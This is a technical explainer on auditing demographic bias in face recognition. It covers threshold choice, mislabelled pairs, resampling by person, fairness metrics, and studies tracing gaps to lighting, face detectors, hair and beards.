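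The Home Office decided to rely on human checks for now and to replace the algorithm. The laboratory tested the replacement, made by Idemia, on photographs of the same volunteers, and the Home Office says police can use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. Cognitec also objects that the test covered an old product. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the police had version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and that Cognitec says its upgrades greatly reduced the bias.

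The police inspectorate reported on the human checks in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of its findings. Some investigators did not know that a search result is a lead rather than evidence, and some did too little further checking. In a small number of cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found officers submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

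These findings weaken the case for keeping the lower threshold, because that case depended on officers to catch the extra false positives and some were not doing so. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match.

The permissive setting may well still be in use. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, cites the inspectorate as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If that is right, the share is far above the 14% that police got with the higher threshold.

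### Wrong labels

A tester needs to know which pairs are genuine, but some labels in large official collections are wrong. If one person has two identities on file, perhaps because of a clerical mistake or a false name, the tester will count two pictures of that person as an impostor pair. The matcher will correctly give the pair a high score, and the tester will record a false match.

Real false matches are so rare that a few mislabeled pairs can outnumber them. In the worked example, group A has an FMR of 0.0032% at threshold 4. Suppose a second group has exactly the same scores, but 1 in 10,000 of its impostor pairs really show one person. Its measured FMR is then about 0.013%, four times as high, entirely because of the labeling errors.

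When one person is filed under two identities, raising the threshold removes few of the resulting false matches. At threshold 5 the true FMR falls to about 0.00003%, but most of the mislabelled pairs still score above the threshold, and the apparent gap grows to almost 300-fold. An auditor who sees one group's FMR stop falling as the threshold rises should therefore suspect the labels. The opposite mistake, filing two people under one identity, raises FNMR by about one percentage point if it affects 1% of the genuine pairs.

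Grother lists twins and siblings as another reason some impostor pairs score as high as genuine ones. Matches between these relatives are real false matches and should stay in the count, or at least be reported separately. The National Physical Laboratory had one pair of identical twins among its volunteers. Their scores against each other were in the range typical of two images of the same person, and the laboratory left those comparisons out of its false positive figures.

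To check the labels, the auditor looks at the highest-scoring impostor pairs and the lowest-scoring genuine pairs in every group. Deleting every impostor pair that looks like one person would remove the matcher's worst mistakes along with the mislabeled pairs. Before deleting a pair, the auditor should ask for other evidence that both images show the same person, such as fingerprints or a shared document number, and apply the same standard to each group.

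In the British test, the labels could have been wrong if a volunteer's own custody photograph was already in the gallery. A correct match to that photograph would have counted as a false positive. But there were no false positives at a threshold of 0.90, where the algorithm recognised 92% of the people it should have, so mislabelled volunteers probably don't explain the gap.

### Few people, many photographs

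The British test ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery, but used only 401 people, or about ten searches each. One person's searches aren't independent, because if a volunteer resembles somebody in the gallery, several of her pictures may produce a false match. Among the 60 black women, an FPIR of 9.9% means about 58 false positives, and as few as six women could have produced them all.

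An auditor who treats every search as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in the results. With 3,914 independent searches, the overall FPIR of 2.7% would have a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. The National Physical Laboratory gives 0.5, about twice as much, which suggests that it allowed for the repeated photographs. The test was therefore only about as informative as 1,000 independent searches. For black women the standard error is 2.6 points, so an FPIR from about 5% to 15% would fit the data.

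The usual way to get such a range is to resample by person. In a test like this one, the auditor would:

1. Draw 60 black women at random from the 60 in the test, allowing repeats, and do the same for each other group.
2. Keep all the searches that belong to each person drawn, counting them twice if the person came up twice.
3. Recalculate the gap.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

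One-to-one tests need a little more care because every impostor pair involves two people. The auditor should again draw people rather than pairs, and use only the pairs in which both people were drawn.

Very small counts make ratios unreliable even after this correction. Wilding and Boffey report that the system produced false positives for black women "almost 100 times more frequently" than for white women at certain settings. This matches the rates at a threshold of 0.80, which were 9.9% for black women and 0.1% for white women. But the test included 82 white women, with about ten searches each, so 0.1% is about one false positive, and one more would have halved the ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, and the lower thresholds give steadier ratios of about 12 and 5.

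### Many groups, many tests

The more groups an auditor compares, the more likely the model is to appear to perform worse on one of them by chance. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if a gap at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when there was no real difference. The National Physical Laboratory made 12 main comparisons by sex, ethnicity and age in its two tables of significance tests. If those comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about 46%.

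The laboratory decided that it didn't need to correct for this, because corrections also make real differences easier to miss. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.4%. The differences between ethnic groups and the difference in FPIR between black women and black men easily pass this stricter limit. The overall difference between women and men fails, with a probability of 2.5%, and the difference by age narrowly fails, at 0.5%. The main finding therefore holds, but the test gives weaker support for a general gap between the sexes.

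Chance can also inflate the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. Suppose an auditor tests 50 groups that all have the same true error rate, and expects ten false matches in each. By luck alone, the worst group will typically have about 17 or 18 and the best three or four, a ratio of about five. Resampling helps here too, provided the auditor compares the observed ratio with the ratios that would arise if every group had the same true rate.

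The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that is not significant as no gap. The laboratory's criteria let it call a system equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, FPIR was 1.2% for black women and 0.0% for black men and white people, but the laboratory judged the differences too small to be significant with this sample. The same caution applies to the Home Office's assurance about the replacement algorithm. A confidence interval for each gap would show the police how large a difference the test could have missed.

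### When fairness measures disagree

Even with correct labels and a large sample, auditors have to choose how to summarise the rates. NIST publishes several measures side by side, including the worst group's rate divided by the best group's, the worst rate divided by the average, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. They can rank the same systems differently, as in this invented example with five groups:

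| | False matches per million impostor pairs | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1.2 |
| System 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 50 | 5 | 2.8 |

System 1 treats one group unusually well, while System 2 treats one group unusually badly. System 2 is fairer if the worst-treated group is compared with the best-treated one. Comparing the worst-treated group with the average instead favors System 1, which most people would probably agree is fairer. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

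Changing the threshold can also shrink the ratio between two groups' error rates while widening the difference. When the threshold in the British test falls from 0.75 to 0.70, the ratio between the FPIRs of black women and white men drops from 24 to 8.5. The system is much fairer by that measure, but the share of searches for black women that return a stranger rises from 38.5% to 71.6%, and the difference between the two groups grows from 37 percentage points to 63.

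An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. The measure should also fit the harm. For police searches, the number of innocent people in each group who end up on a candidate list seems more useful than any ratio. Whatever the measure, the auditor should also publish each group's two error rates at the threshold the system actually uses, which the British police have declined to give.

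## Photographing the same people under different conditions

If a gap remains after checking the threshold, labels and sample, the photographs may be the cause. The most direct test is to photograph the same people under different conditions. The tester photographs each volunteer with several cameras on the same day, then compares every picture with the same reference portrait, using the same matcher.

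Suppose FNMR is 1% in both group X and group Y with the first camera, but 2% in group X and 6% in group Y with the second. The volunteers had the same faces and hairstyles at both cameras, so these alone can't explain why a gap appeared with the second. Something about that camera makes people harder to recognise and affects group Y more, much as poor light affected women more at airport C.

A gap that stays the same with every camera is harder to interpret, because it could come from the matcher or from a flaw the cameras share. In 2019, for example, Grother and colleagues noted that many offices still took enrolment photographs with cameras that do not detect the face and set the exposure for it.

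### Eleven cameras and one matcher

The US Department of Homeland Security has run experiments of this kind since 2018 as scenario tests, which test complete systems on recruited volunteers in a controlled imitation of real use. In the first, eleven commercial systems each photographed a varied group of 363 people. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) ran the pictures through one leading commercial matcher. They estimated each volunteer's skin reflectance from an enrolment portrait, then used regression to relate the genuine scores to skin reflectance, gender, age, height, eyewear and race.

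Volunteers with darker skin got lower genuine scores and took longer to get through. Skin reflectance had the strongest effect of any characteristic and predicted the results better than self-reported race. It was also the only characteristic whose effect on accuracy varied between systems. The effect was smaller in systems that were more accurate overall, and it almost vanished in the most accurate one.

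The matcher did not give lower scores to people with dark skin with every camera, so the capture system must contribute to the difference. The matcher may contribute too, because another matcher might have been less affected by the worse pictures. A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the threshold, so a drop from a very high score to a fairly high one doesn't affect the traveller.

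Sirotin and Vemury (2021) reported a much larger follow-up from the same laboratory, covering 148 combinations of camera and matcher with 422 volunteers in 2019 and 560 in 2020. For each combination, they built a statistical model that kept only the characteristics that improved the prediction of genuine scores. Face lightness remained in 61% of the models and race in 6%, always alongside lightness. The 148 results are not independent, since they come from two sets of volunteers, but the pattern is not specific to one matcher.

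The follow-up also varied the reference photo. With references from earlier days, gender remained a factor in 46% of the models, and men generally scored higher than women. When the researchers used good portraits from the same day, that share fell by more than half. Much of the difference between women and men therefore seems to come from how their appearance changes between photographs. The larger difference would apply at a passport gate, which may compare a traveller with a picture several years old.

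### Border photos, portraits and mugshots

NIST's large collections allow a rougher comparison. People born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMR in border photos, but black people had the lowest in US mugshots. With one of the more accurate algorithms, FNMR in the mugshots was 0.21% for black men, 0.62% for white men, 0.36% for black women and 0.77% for white women.

Grother and colleagues found that dark-skinned travellers were underexposed in the border photos, often because of bright lights in the background. They did not find this in the mugshots. American police forces have had standards for mugshots since the 1990s that explicitly consider both dark and light skin.

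Comparing results from mugshots and border photos is weaker evidence than the volunteer experiments because the people differ as well as the conditions. The mugshots show people arrested in the United States, sorted by race, while the border photos show travellers sorted by country of birth. The portraits from immigration applications are a better comparison because they come from the same 24 countries as the border photos. When NIST compared these portraits with each other, errors were so rare that it could hardly measure any gap. When it compared a portrait with a border photo, error rates rose and the pattern by region appeared. Even then, the more accurate algorithms' error rates usually differed between countries by only a factor of two or three.

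Good photography therefore seems to shrink the FNMR gap, but underexposure may not be the whole reason. Border photos also have cropped and off-centre faces, turned heads and poor resolution. Eastern Europeans had the next highest rates after people from Africa and the Caribbean, which underexposure of dark skin can't explain. Overexposure of fair skin might explain it, but NIST did not measure brightness or contrast.

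Height is another possible cause, because it may affect the lighting. The border cameras stood at a fixed height, and an officer turned them towards each face. Grother and colleagues suggest that a very tall traveller may have bright ceiling lights behind the head, which would make the camera underexpose the face.

Distance from the camera can also change the pitch, the angle at which the face tilts up or down relative to the camera. If someone looks straight ahead with their eyes 15 centimetres above the lens, the camera catches the face at an angle of about 4 degrees from two metres away and about 17 degrees from half a metre. In *Identification error characteristics by race and sex* (2019), NIST expects pitch to vary little in mugshots because the camera stands about two metres away and the police usually tell people to look at it. Pitch can vary more at a kiosk in a narrow lane, where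 people stand closer and nobody tells them to look at the camera.

According to Grother, the "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which operators can expect face recognition to work, includes up to 5 degrees of pitch in either direction. The best software now works at much steeper angles. In the 2026 search for Grother's own portrait, photos with 40 and 55 degrees of pitch still returned it as the top match. These photos were all of one man, so they can't be used to measure gaps between groups, but they suggest that pitch matters most with older software.

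The volunteer data fit this account but don't prove it. Height appeared in at least 43% of Sirotin and Vemury's models. In some of these, scores fell as height increased, and in others they were lower for people much taller or shorter than average. Sirotin and Vemury suspect that the camera's position causes these effects. An auditor could test this by photographing the same people with the camera at different heights.

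### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

A more recent scenario test shows how to trace a gap to a single component. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), Cook, Cuffney and colleagues tested two kiosks for processing travellers, which they call System A and System B. Both were already in limited use and awaiting wider deployment. Each kiosk had to produce one usable picture of each of 624 volunteers. The matcher was not used, so all the errors are failures to acquire.

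System A failed on 2 people (0.3%) and System B on 44 (7.1%). Only one person had a failure on both systems. Since the same people used both kiosks, differences in who was tested can't explain the gap.

System B failed on 9.4% of black volunteers and 4.0% of white volunteers. It also failed on 24.1% of people with a head covering, compared with 4.6% of people without one. The researchers measured skin lightness at the temples with a colormeter, a device that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. System B failed on 17.7% of the volunteers in the darkest band.

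These characteristics overlap. Older people more often wear glasses, for example, so a raw difference by age may really be due to glasses. To separate them, Cook and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the odds of failure, the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing. They started with race, age, sex, height, skin lightness, glasses and head coverings, and kept those that improved the model enough to justify the added complexity. For System B, four remained:

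| Characteristic | Modelled failure rate, System B |
|---|---|
| Skin, lightest to darkest | 0.45% to 8.03% |
| Head covering, without to with | 1.43% to 8.89% |
| Glasses, without to with | 1.43% to 9.04% |
| Age, youngest to oldest | 0.53% to 4.40% |

Each row changes one characteristic and sets the others to their average, or to none for glasses and head coverings. That is why the figure for the darkest skin is well below the 17.7% in the raw data, which includes people wearing glasses and head coverings.

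The paper's table of volunteers appears to have its "yes" and "no" columns swapped. It lists 429 people with glasses at System B and 195 without, and 545 with head coverings and 79 without. System B failed on 15.38% of people with glasses and 3.26% of people without. Those rates give 44 failures in total if 195 people wore glasses, and 72 if 429 did. The same check gives 79 people with head coverings, not 545.

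### Swapping the face detector

System B found faces with a Haar cascade from the free software library OpenCV. This method looks for patterns of light and dark rectangles, such as an eye region darker than the cheeks below it. Poor exposure can weaken these patterns, so the detector was a plausible cause of the problem.

Cook and colleagues ran three free face detectors on the pictures from System A: OpenCV's Haar cascade, an older detector from the Dlib library, and one based on a neural network. They did the same with the enrolment portraits, for which volunteers had faced the camera against a grey background without glasses or head coverings.

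| Pictures | OpenCV | Dlib | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0% |
| Enrolment portraits | 0.32% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, all three detectors get the same 622 pictures. OpenCV missed the face in 52 of them, Dlib in 25 and the neural network in none, so the differences are due to the detectors alone. The neural network's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, but that is far below the rates of the other two.

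The paper's abstract gives modelled failure rates from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest, a much wider range than System B's. Those rates are for the OpenCV detector on System A's pictures. Neither kiosk had a modelled failure rate of 24%. System A used a different detector, so it failed on only two people.

In the model for OpenCV, skin lightness, glasses and head coverings mattered, as they had for System B. Age did not, so its effect at System B may have come from another part of the kiosk. Dlib had a different weakness, with a modelled failure rate that rose from 0.02% for the shortest volunteers to 22.8% for the tallest. Both detectors worked on the same pictures, so the kiosk's pictures of tall people were evidently good enough for OpenCV but not for Dlib.

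The bottom row helps explain how such a product could get as far as it did. Anyone who tested the OpenCV detector on tidy portraits would have found almost no failures and no gap to investigate. But compared with the kiosk pictures, the portraits had better light, bare heads and no glasses, so this row doesn't show which of these made the difference.

The camera and the detector caused the gap together. The old detector worked on good portraits, and the neural network worked on hurried kiosk pictures. Only the combination of the old detector and hurried pictures failed, so changing either one would have fixed most of the problem. The detector is much easier to change, since OpenCV can also run the neural network.

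### How far the inference goes

The researchers left out System B's pictures because of selection bias. System B had rejected people unevenly, and it accepted only pictures in which its own OpenCV detector had found a face. Running OpenCV on those pictures again would have produced few failures and made the detector look reliable.

But System B also returned many pictures that then failed its quality check. The neural network could have been run on all of System B's pictures, including the rejected ones. If it had found the missing faces, that would have shown that the detector caused those failures, and if it had not, that System B's camera had a separate problem. The swap shows that an OpenCV detector can produce failures like System B's, which is strong evidence but not proof that it produced those 44. Checking whether the same people failed in both cases would strengthen the evidence.

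The design has two other weaknesses. Everyone used System A before System B, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison between the kiosks. Sending half the volunteers to System B first would have shown whether the order mattered. An operator also started each capture at System B, while System A ran by itself. It seems very unlikely that either weakness produced a twentyfold difference that tracks skin lightness, and neither can affect the detector swap, which uses one set of pictures.

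The small number of failures is a bigger problem. The full model for System B estimated eight effects from 44 failures, but a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per effect. The 8.03% for the darkest skin has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 3% and 20%. Dlib's 22.8% for the tallest volunteers has a standard error of 12 points.

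The model also has no interaction terms, which would allow one characteristic to change the effect of another. This amounts to assuming that glasses multiply the odds of failure by about 7 for everybody. On that assumption, someone of average age with the darkest skin and glasses would fail about 37% of the time, but the true figure could be higher or lower if the effect of glasses depends on skin tone. Cook and colleagues left interactions out to avoid fitting noise, which is reasonable with 44 failures, but without them the model can't identify the people the kiosk served worst.

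Finally, the selection procedure dropped race, and it would be easy to read too much into that. The procedure looks for the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln \hat{L}$$

Here *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, *n* is the number of people, and $\hat{L}$ measures how well the model fits. With 624 people, an extra quantity is worth adding only if it improves the fit by at least 6.4 on this scale. Skin lightness needs one quantity, while race, in the three categories "Black", "White" and "Other", needs two and so has to improve the fit by 12.9. These thresholds correspond roughly to significance levels of 1% for skin lightness and 0.2% for race.

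Race also overlaps heavily with skin lightness, so it can explain little more once lightness is in the model. The result is evidence that skin lightness predicted failure better than three broad racial categories did. Other factors associated with race may also have mattered, and System B still failed on black volunteers at more than twice the rate it did on white volunteers.

### Skin tone, or light on the skin?

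Other researchers have concluded that dark skin is not the reason face recognition is less accurate for black people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes the best-known experiment, by Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020). Earlier comparisons of black and white Americans had not separated the effects of skin tone and face shape, so the researchers looked only at black men, using the MORPH collection of mugshots. Three people rated the skin tone in each picture on a six-point scale, and the researchers used a rating if at least two of them agreed.

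The experiment then compared two sets of impostor pairs, one from the top of the score range, where only one pair in 10,000 scores as high, and one from the middle. If dark skin caused false matches, the top set should have contained more dark-skinned men than the middle set. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), the experiment suggested that darker skin was not the driving cause.

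This result is compatible with that of Cook and colleagues because the two concern different errors. Krishnapriya and colleagues studied pairs of strangers whom the matcher scored as similar. The scenario tests measured low scores between images of the same person and faces that the system failed to detect. An underexposed photo may well make a man harder to match to other photos of him without making him look more like anyone else.

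The two sides also measured skin differently. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared colormeter readings from 345 volunteers with estimates from their photographs. Estimates for the same person varied greatly between photographs, and only tighter control of the camera and surroundings reduced the variation. The study also tested the Fitzpatrick scale, which inspired the ratings of the MORPH mugshots. Dermatologists devised the scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Volunteers' self-reported Fitzpatrick types were more closely related to their race than to their measured skin lightness.

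Bad measurements of skin can make race look like the cause when it isn't. Suppose skin lightness averages 35 among black volunteers and 55 among white volunteers, and only lightness affects the face recognition system's errors. The camera adds random variation as large as the real spread within each group. If a black and a white volunteer both get a reading of 45, the best guess at their true lightness is 40 for the black volunteer and 50 for the white one, because each reading is probably farther from the group's average than the true value is. Race now helps predict the system's errors, but only because it helps correct the bad readings. In their simulations, Howard and colleagues found that noisy readings could lead a selection procedure to wrongly pick race.

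This weakens the case against skin tone as an explanation, since unreliable ratings could have hidden a real effect among the men in the mugshots. It slightly strengthens the 2019 result from Cook and colleagues, who also estimated skin reflectance from photographs and found that it predicted scores better than race did, despite any noise in those estimates.

Exposure may also affect false matches. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), Wu and colleagues studied the brightness of the face in the picture, which depends on both the lighting and the skin. They found a higher FMR for impostor pairs in which both faces are too dark or both are too bright, plausibly because badly exposed faces lose the detail that distinguishes people.

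However, exposure is unlikely to explain the main gap. In the mugshots that Krishnapriya's group used, FMR was about ten times higher for black Americans than for white Americans. Even if every black pair were badly exposed and every white pair well exposed, bad exposure would have to multiply FMR by ten to explain the whole gap. Grother and colleagues also found large FMR gaps in good-quality portraits, where exposure should matter little. The evidence that lighting affects false non-matches and failures to acquire is much stronger, although most of it comes from one laboratory.

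### Changing the light itself

In all of these studies, skin lightness is something the researchers measured and did not change. Volunteers with darker skin may also have differed in other ways that affected the pictures. An auditor who wants to know whether lighting causes the gap has to change the lighting, which is easy enough to do with the volunteers already in the room:

1. Recruit people who vary widely in skin lightness and height within each group, and measure their skin with a colormeter rather than from the test pictures.
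2. Photograph everyone at the kiosk as installed, with an extra lamp on the face, and with the camera at eye level, in a random order for each person.
3. Keep every picture, including the ones that the kiosk rejects.
4. Run the kiosk's own detector and matcher, and at least one modern alternative to each, on all the pictures.
5. Compare the failure-to-acquire rate and FNMR for each group in each condition, and resample by person to get the uncertainty.

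If the gap closes under the lamp, the airport has a remedy, even if nobody can say whether the cause was the old light or a detector that couldn't work well in it. If a modern detector also closes the gap in the old light, the airport can choose the cheaper fix. If the gap remains when everyone's face is level and well exposed, some other difference must be causing it, perhaps in the matcher or in how much of the face is covered by hair and clothing.

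## Comparing groups on photographs matched for appearance

An airport can change its lamps, but it can't ask women and men to swap hairstyles for an afternoon. Large photograph collections offer a substitute, because they already contain some women with cropped hair and some men with long hair. An auditor can pick out images in which the two groups look alike in one respect, and then check whether the gap is still there. Building and using such a matched test set takes five steps:

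1. Choose a feature that could plausibly affect the scores, such as how much of the face is visible.
2. Measure it in every image, usually with software, and check a sample from each group by eye.
3. Select images so that the groups are alike on the feature, for example by pairing each woman's image with the most similar man's image.
4. Confirm that the groups now match, and note who dropped out.
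5. Recompute FMR and FNMR for each group with the same matcher.

If the gap closes, the feature or something correlated with it probably accounts for the gap. This is weaker evidence than the volunteer experiments give, because matching compares existing photographs without changing anyone's hair. Hair is also a mediator, like makeup, so matching photographs in a test set doesn't remove the gap at the gate.

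### Four filters that left the gap in place

Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested four popular explanations for lower accuracy on women: facial expression, camera angle, hair over the forehead and makeup. They used ArcFace, a free matcher on which much of this research relies, and four sets of photographs, including MORPH's mugshots of white and black people. They removed photographs with the suspect feature instead of pairing images. For example, they removed any in which hair or a hat covered at least 10% of the forehead.

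Their measure was d-prime, the distance between the average genuine score and the average impostor score, in units of the scores' typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{genuine}} - \mu_{\text{impostor}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{genuine}} + \sigma^2_{\text{impostor}})/2}}$$

A higher d-prime means that the matcher separates people better. In the white mugshots it was 9.64 for men and 8.27 for women, a gap of 1.38. The filters changed that gap as follows:

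| Images kept (white mugshots) | Gap in d-prime |
|---|---|
| All | 1.38 |
| Neutral expressions only | 1.03 |
| Head within 5 degrees of level | 1.25 or 1.29, depending on the software |
| Forehead clear | 1.34 |
| No makeup on women | 0.87 |

Albiero and colleagues called these negative results because women's d-prime stayed lower every time. Applying all the filters together left very few images in most of the sets. In the mugshots of Black people, the set that kept the most images of women, the d-prime gap fell only from 1.62 to 1.48.

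"Negative" seems too strong a word for the makeup result, since removing makeup cut the gap in the white mugshots by more than a third. That single figure also combines two opposite changes. Without makeup, women's genuine scores rose, which lowers FNMR, but their impostor scores also rose, which raises FMR.

The forehead filter had a different weakness. A clear forehead doesn't tell us whether hair covers the ears, cheeks or jaw.

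### Matching the whole visible face

In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined hair again, this time measuring the whole face. Software labelled each pixel as face or something else, such as hair, neck or clothing. Among the mugshots, most images in which the face filled about 25% to 45% of the cropped picture were of women, while men's faces more often filled 45% to 70%.

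The researchers then made the visible parts of the face more similar across images. First, they blacked out the areas of every image that showed face in fewer than 10% of the women's images. Then, for each woman's image, they looked for the man's image whose visible face overlapped most with hers. They measured overlap as intersection over union, the area that both faces cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If the two faces share 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, the overlap is 0.8.

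In both the white and the black mugshots, women's FNMR fell to men's level or slightly below it. Balancing makeup as well lowered white women's FNMR further. In web photographs of Asian celebrities, women's FNMR stayed higher than men's, but the gap narrowed at each step. Women's FMR in the mugshots stayed higher than men's throughout.

Hair had therefore gone from a rejected explanation to a leading one within about a year, mainly because the researchers measured it better. The FNMR gap disappeared when they changed the test images without retraining ArcFace, whose training data was only about 27% female. A shortage of women in the training data therefore can't explain the gap by itself. It could still contribute if training on more half-covered faces would make a matcher more accurate on them.

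The price of matching was a much smaller sample. These are the numbers for the white mugshots:

| Stage | Women's images (women) | Men's images (men) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,941 (2,798) | 35,276 (8,835) |
| Matched on visible face | 4,730 (2,095) | 4,730 (2,799) |
| Also balanced on makeup | 2,702 (1,458) | 2,702 (1,863) |

The procedure removed three quarters of the women's images. The published steps would pair every woman's image with a man's, so Albiero and colleagues must have applied another rule, perhaps dropping a woman's image when another had the same best match. The remaining images presumably show the women whose visible faces most resemble men's, for example because they have short or tied-back hair, so the result may not hold for other women.

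Genuine pairs are even scarcer, because a person with only one surviving image provides none. The 2,702 images of 1,458 women could yield as few as 1,244 genuine pairs. An FNMR of 1% would then mean about 12 errors, so a claim that women's FNMR is slightly *lower* than men's needs a margin of error.

### Face shape, beards and false matches

Albiero and colleagues suggested that women still had a higher false match rate (FMR) because their faces are inherently more alike, perhaps because of their size and shape. To test this, they took one embedding per person and used software to merge the closest ones into clusters. Women's embeddings merged at shorter distances than men's.

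This doesn't explain much, because the distances come from the matcher and largely restate the finding that it gives pairs of women higher scores. Among the Asian celebrities, women and men clustered at similar distances with ArcFace, and the order slightly reversed with a matcher trained on equal numbers of women and men. If changing the matcher can reverse the order for the same faces, the similarity is at least partly a property of the matcher.

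*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes three direct tests of face shape. The researchers used 1,618 photographs of 583 women and 480 men, taken with a scanner that also recorded the face in three dimensions. First, they compared wide faces with narrow ones. Second, they removed the men with the longest and shortest faces until men's face heights varied about as little as women's. Third, they paired women and men with nearly the same ratio of face width to height, which left 464 images of each. None of this noticeably changed the scores or the gap between women and men.

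These tests are evidence against three simple measurements as explanations, but they don't cover noses, jaws or any other aspect of face shape. The width test was also unlikely to find anything, because ArcFace works on faces that have been aligned and resized to a standard image size, which removes most information about size in millimetres.

Men's facial hair is a better candidate explanation for the gap. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues point out that a bearded man and a clean-shaven man are easy to tell apart. Their software found facial hair in 70% of white men's mugshots and 90% of black men's. Varied beards might therefore lower men's FMR and account for part of the gap.

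To test this, Bhatta and colleagues removed every image labelled as bald or as having facial hair. They then paired women's and men's images whose hair regions overlapped by more than 0.8. Here d-prime measures the distance between women's scores and men's scores, so zero means no gap. With ArcFace the results were:

| Photographs | Images per gender after matching | Gap in impostor scores | Gap in genuine scores |
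|---|---|---|---|
| White mugshots | 684 | 0.246 → 0.185 | 0.208 → 0.004 |
| Black mugshots | 2,127 | 0.509 → 0.129 | 0.283 → 0.003 |
| White people photographed at Notre Dame university | 344 | 0.224 → 0.061 | 0.228 → 0.000 |

To convert the impostor figures into false match rates (FMRs), suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold gives men an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Black women's FMR would then be 6.6 times the men's before matching and 1.7 times after. In the white mugshots, the ratio would fall only from 2.6 to 2.0. The tails of the real score distributions may differ from those of bell curves, so an auditor should compute FMR directly.

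With ArcFace, matching removed about three quarters of the impostor gap in the mugshots of black people and in the Notre Dame photographs, but only 24% in the mugshots of white people. With the matcher trained on equal numbers of women and men, it removed 61% of the gap in the mugshots of white people. So hair and beards seem to account for much of the impostor gap, but how much depends on the photographs and the matcher.

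A smaller gap between men and women doesn't necessarily mean that the matcher makes fewer errors on women. Beards may explain why it rarely confuses two men. If every man shaved, the gap might close, but the matcher would still confuse women just as often. In two of the three collections, the improvement on genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) came from the women, whose scores rose slightly while men's hardly changed.

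Bhatta and colleagues also found that, among white women's mugshots, pairs with a lot of hair in one image and little in the other scored lower than pairs with similar amounts in both. This fits Sirotin and Vemury's finding that gender mattered much less when the reference portrait came from the same day. An auditor should match pairs of images and not only single images, because two groups can have the same mix of hairstyles while one group changes them more often.

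The software that labels images can also be less accurate for one group than another. Bhatta and colleagues checked 100 clean-shaven white men and 100 clean-shaven black men by eye. The software had labelled 81 of the white men correctly, but only 32 of the black men. Most clean-shaven black men therefore could not enter the matched set, and those who could may have been unusual in some way.

### Could a random sample do the same?

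A gap might shrink in a small matched set by chance. Bhatta and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets with the same numbers of people and images as their matched sets. For the mugshots of black people, the random subsets had an average impostor gap of 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.019. The matched set's gap was 0.129, almost 20 standard deviations lower, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

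With ArcFace, the genuine gaps shrank by 98% or more, compared with 75% for black people's impostor gap, but the evidence for the genuine reductions is weaker. The random subsets of black mugshots had an average genuine gap of 0.305 with a standard deviation of 0.147, so the matched set's gap was about two standard deviations below average. For the Notre Dame photographs, it was only 1.2 standard deviations below. Bhatta and colleagues consider their results highly unlikely to be chance because the matched sets fall more than one standard deviation from the average, but if the gaps follow a bell curve, about one random subset in six would fall that far below it.

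Random groups can also show whether unequal sample sizes caused a gap. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, studied 47 attributes in 3.3 million celebrity photographs, using ArcFace and an older free matcher called FaceNet. For each attribute, they drew six random control groups the same size as the set of images with the attribute, and six the same size as the set without it.

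At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, FaceNet's false non-match rate was 42.5% for women and 33.3% for men. In control groups of the same sizes, it was 32.4% and 32.5%, so the unequal numbers of women and men didn't produce the gap.

Terhörst and colleagues turned this check into a validity score. If $e_+$ and $e_-$ are the error rates of the two sets of control groups, the score is in effect

$$v = 1 - \left|1 - \frac{e_+}{e_-}\right|$$

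(The paper prints $1 - e_+/e_-$, which would be close to zero when the controls agree, but its results match the version above.) The paper treats a comparison as valid if the score is at least 0.9, meaning the controls differ by at most 10%.

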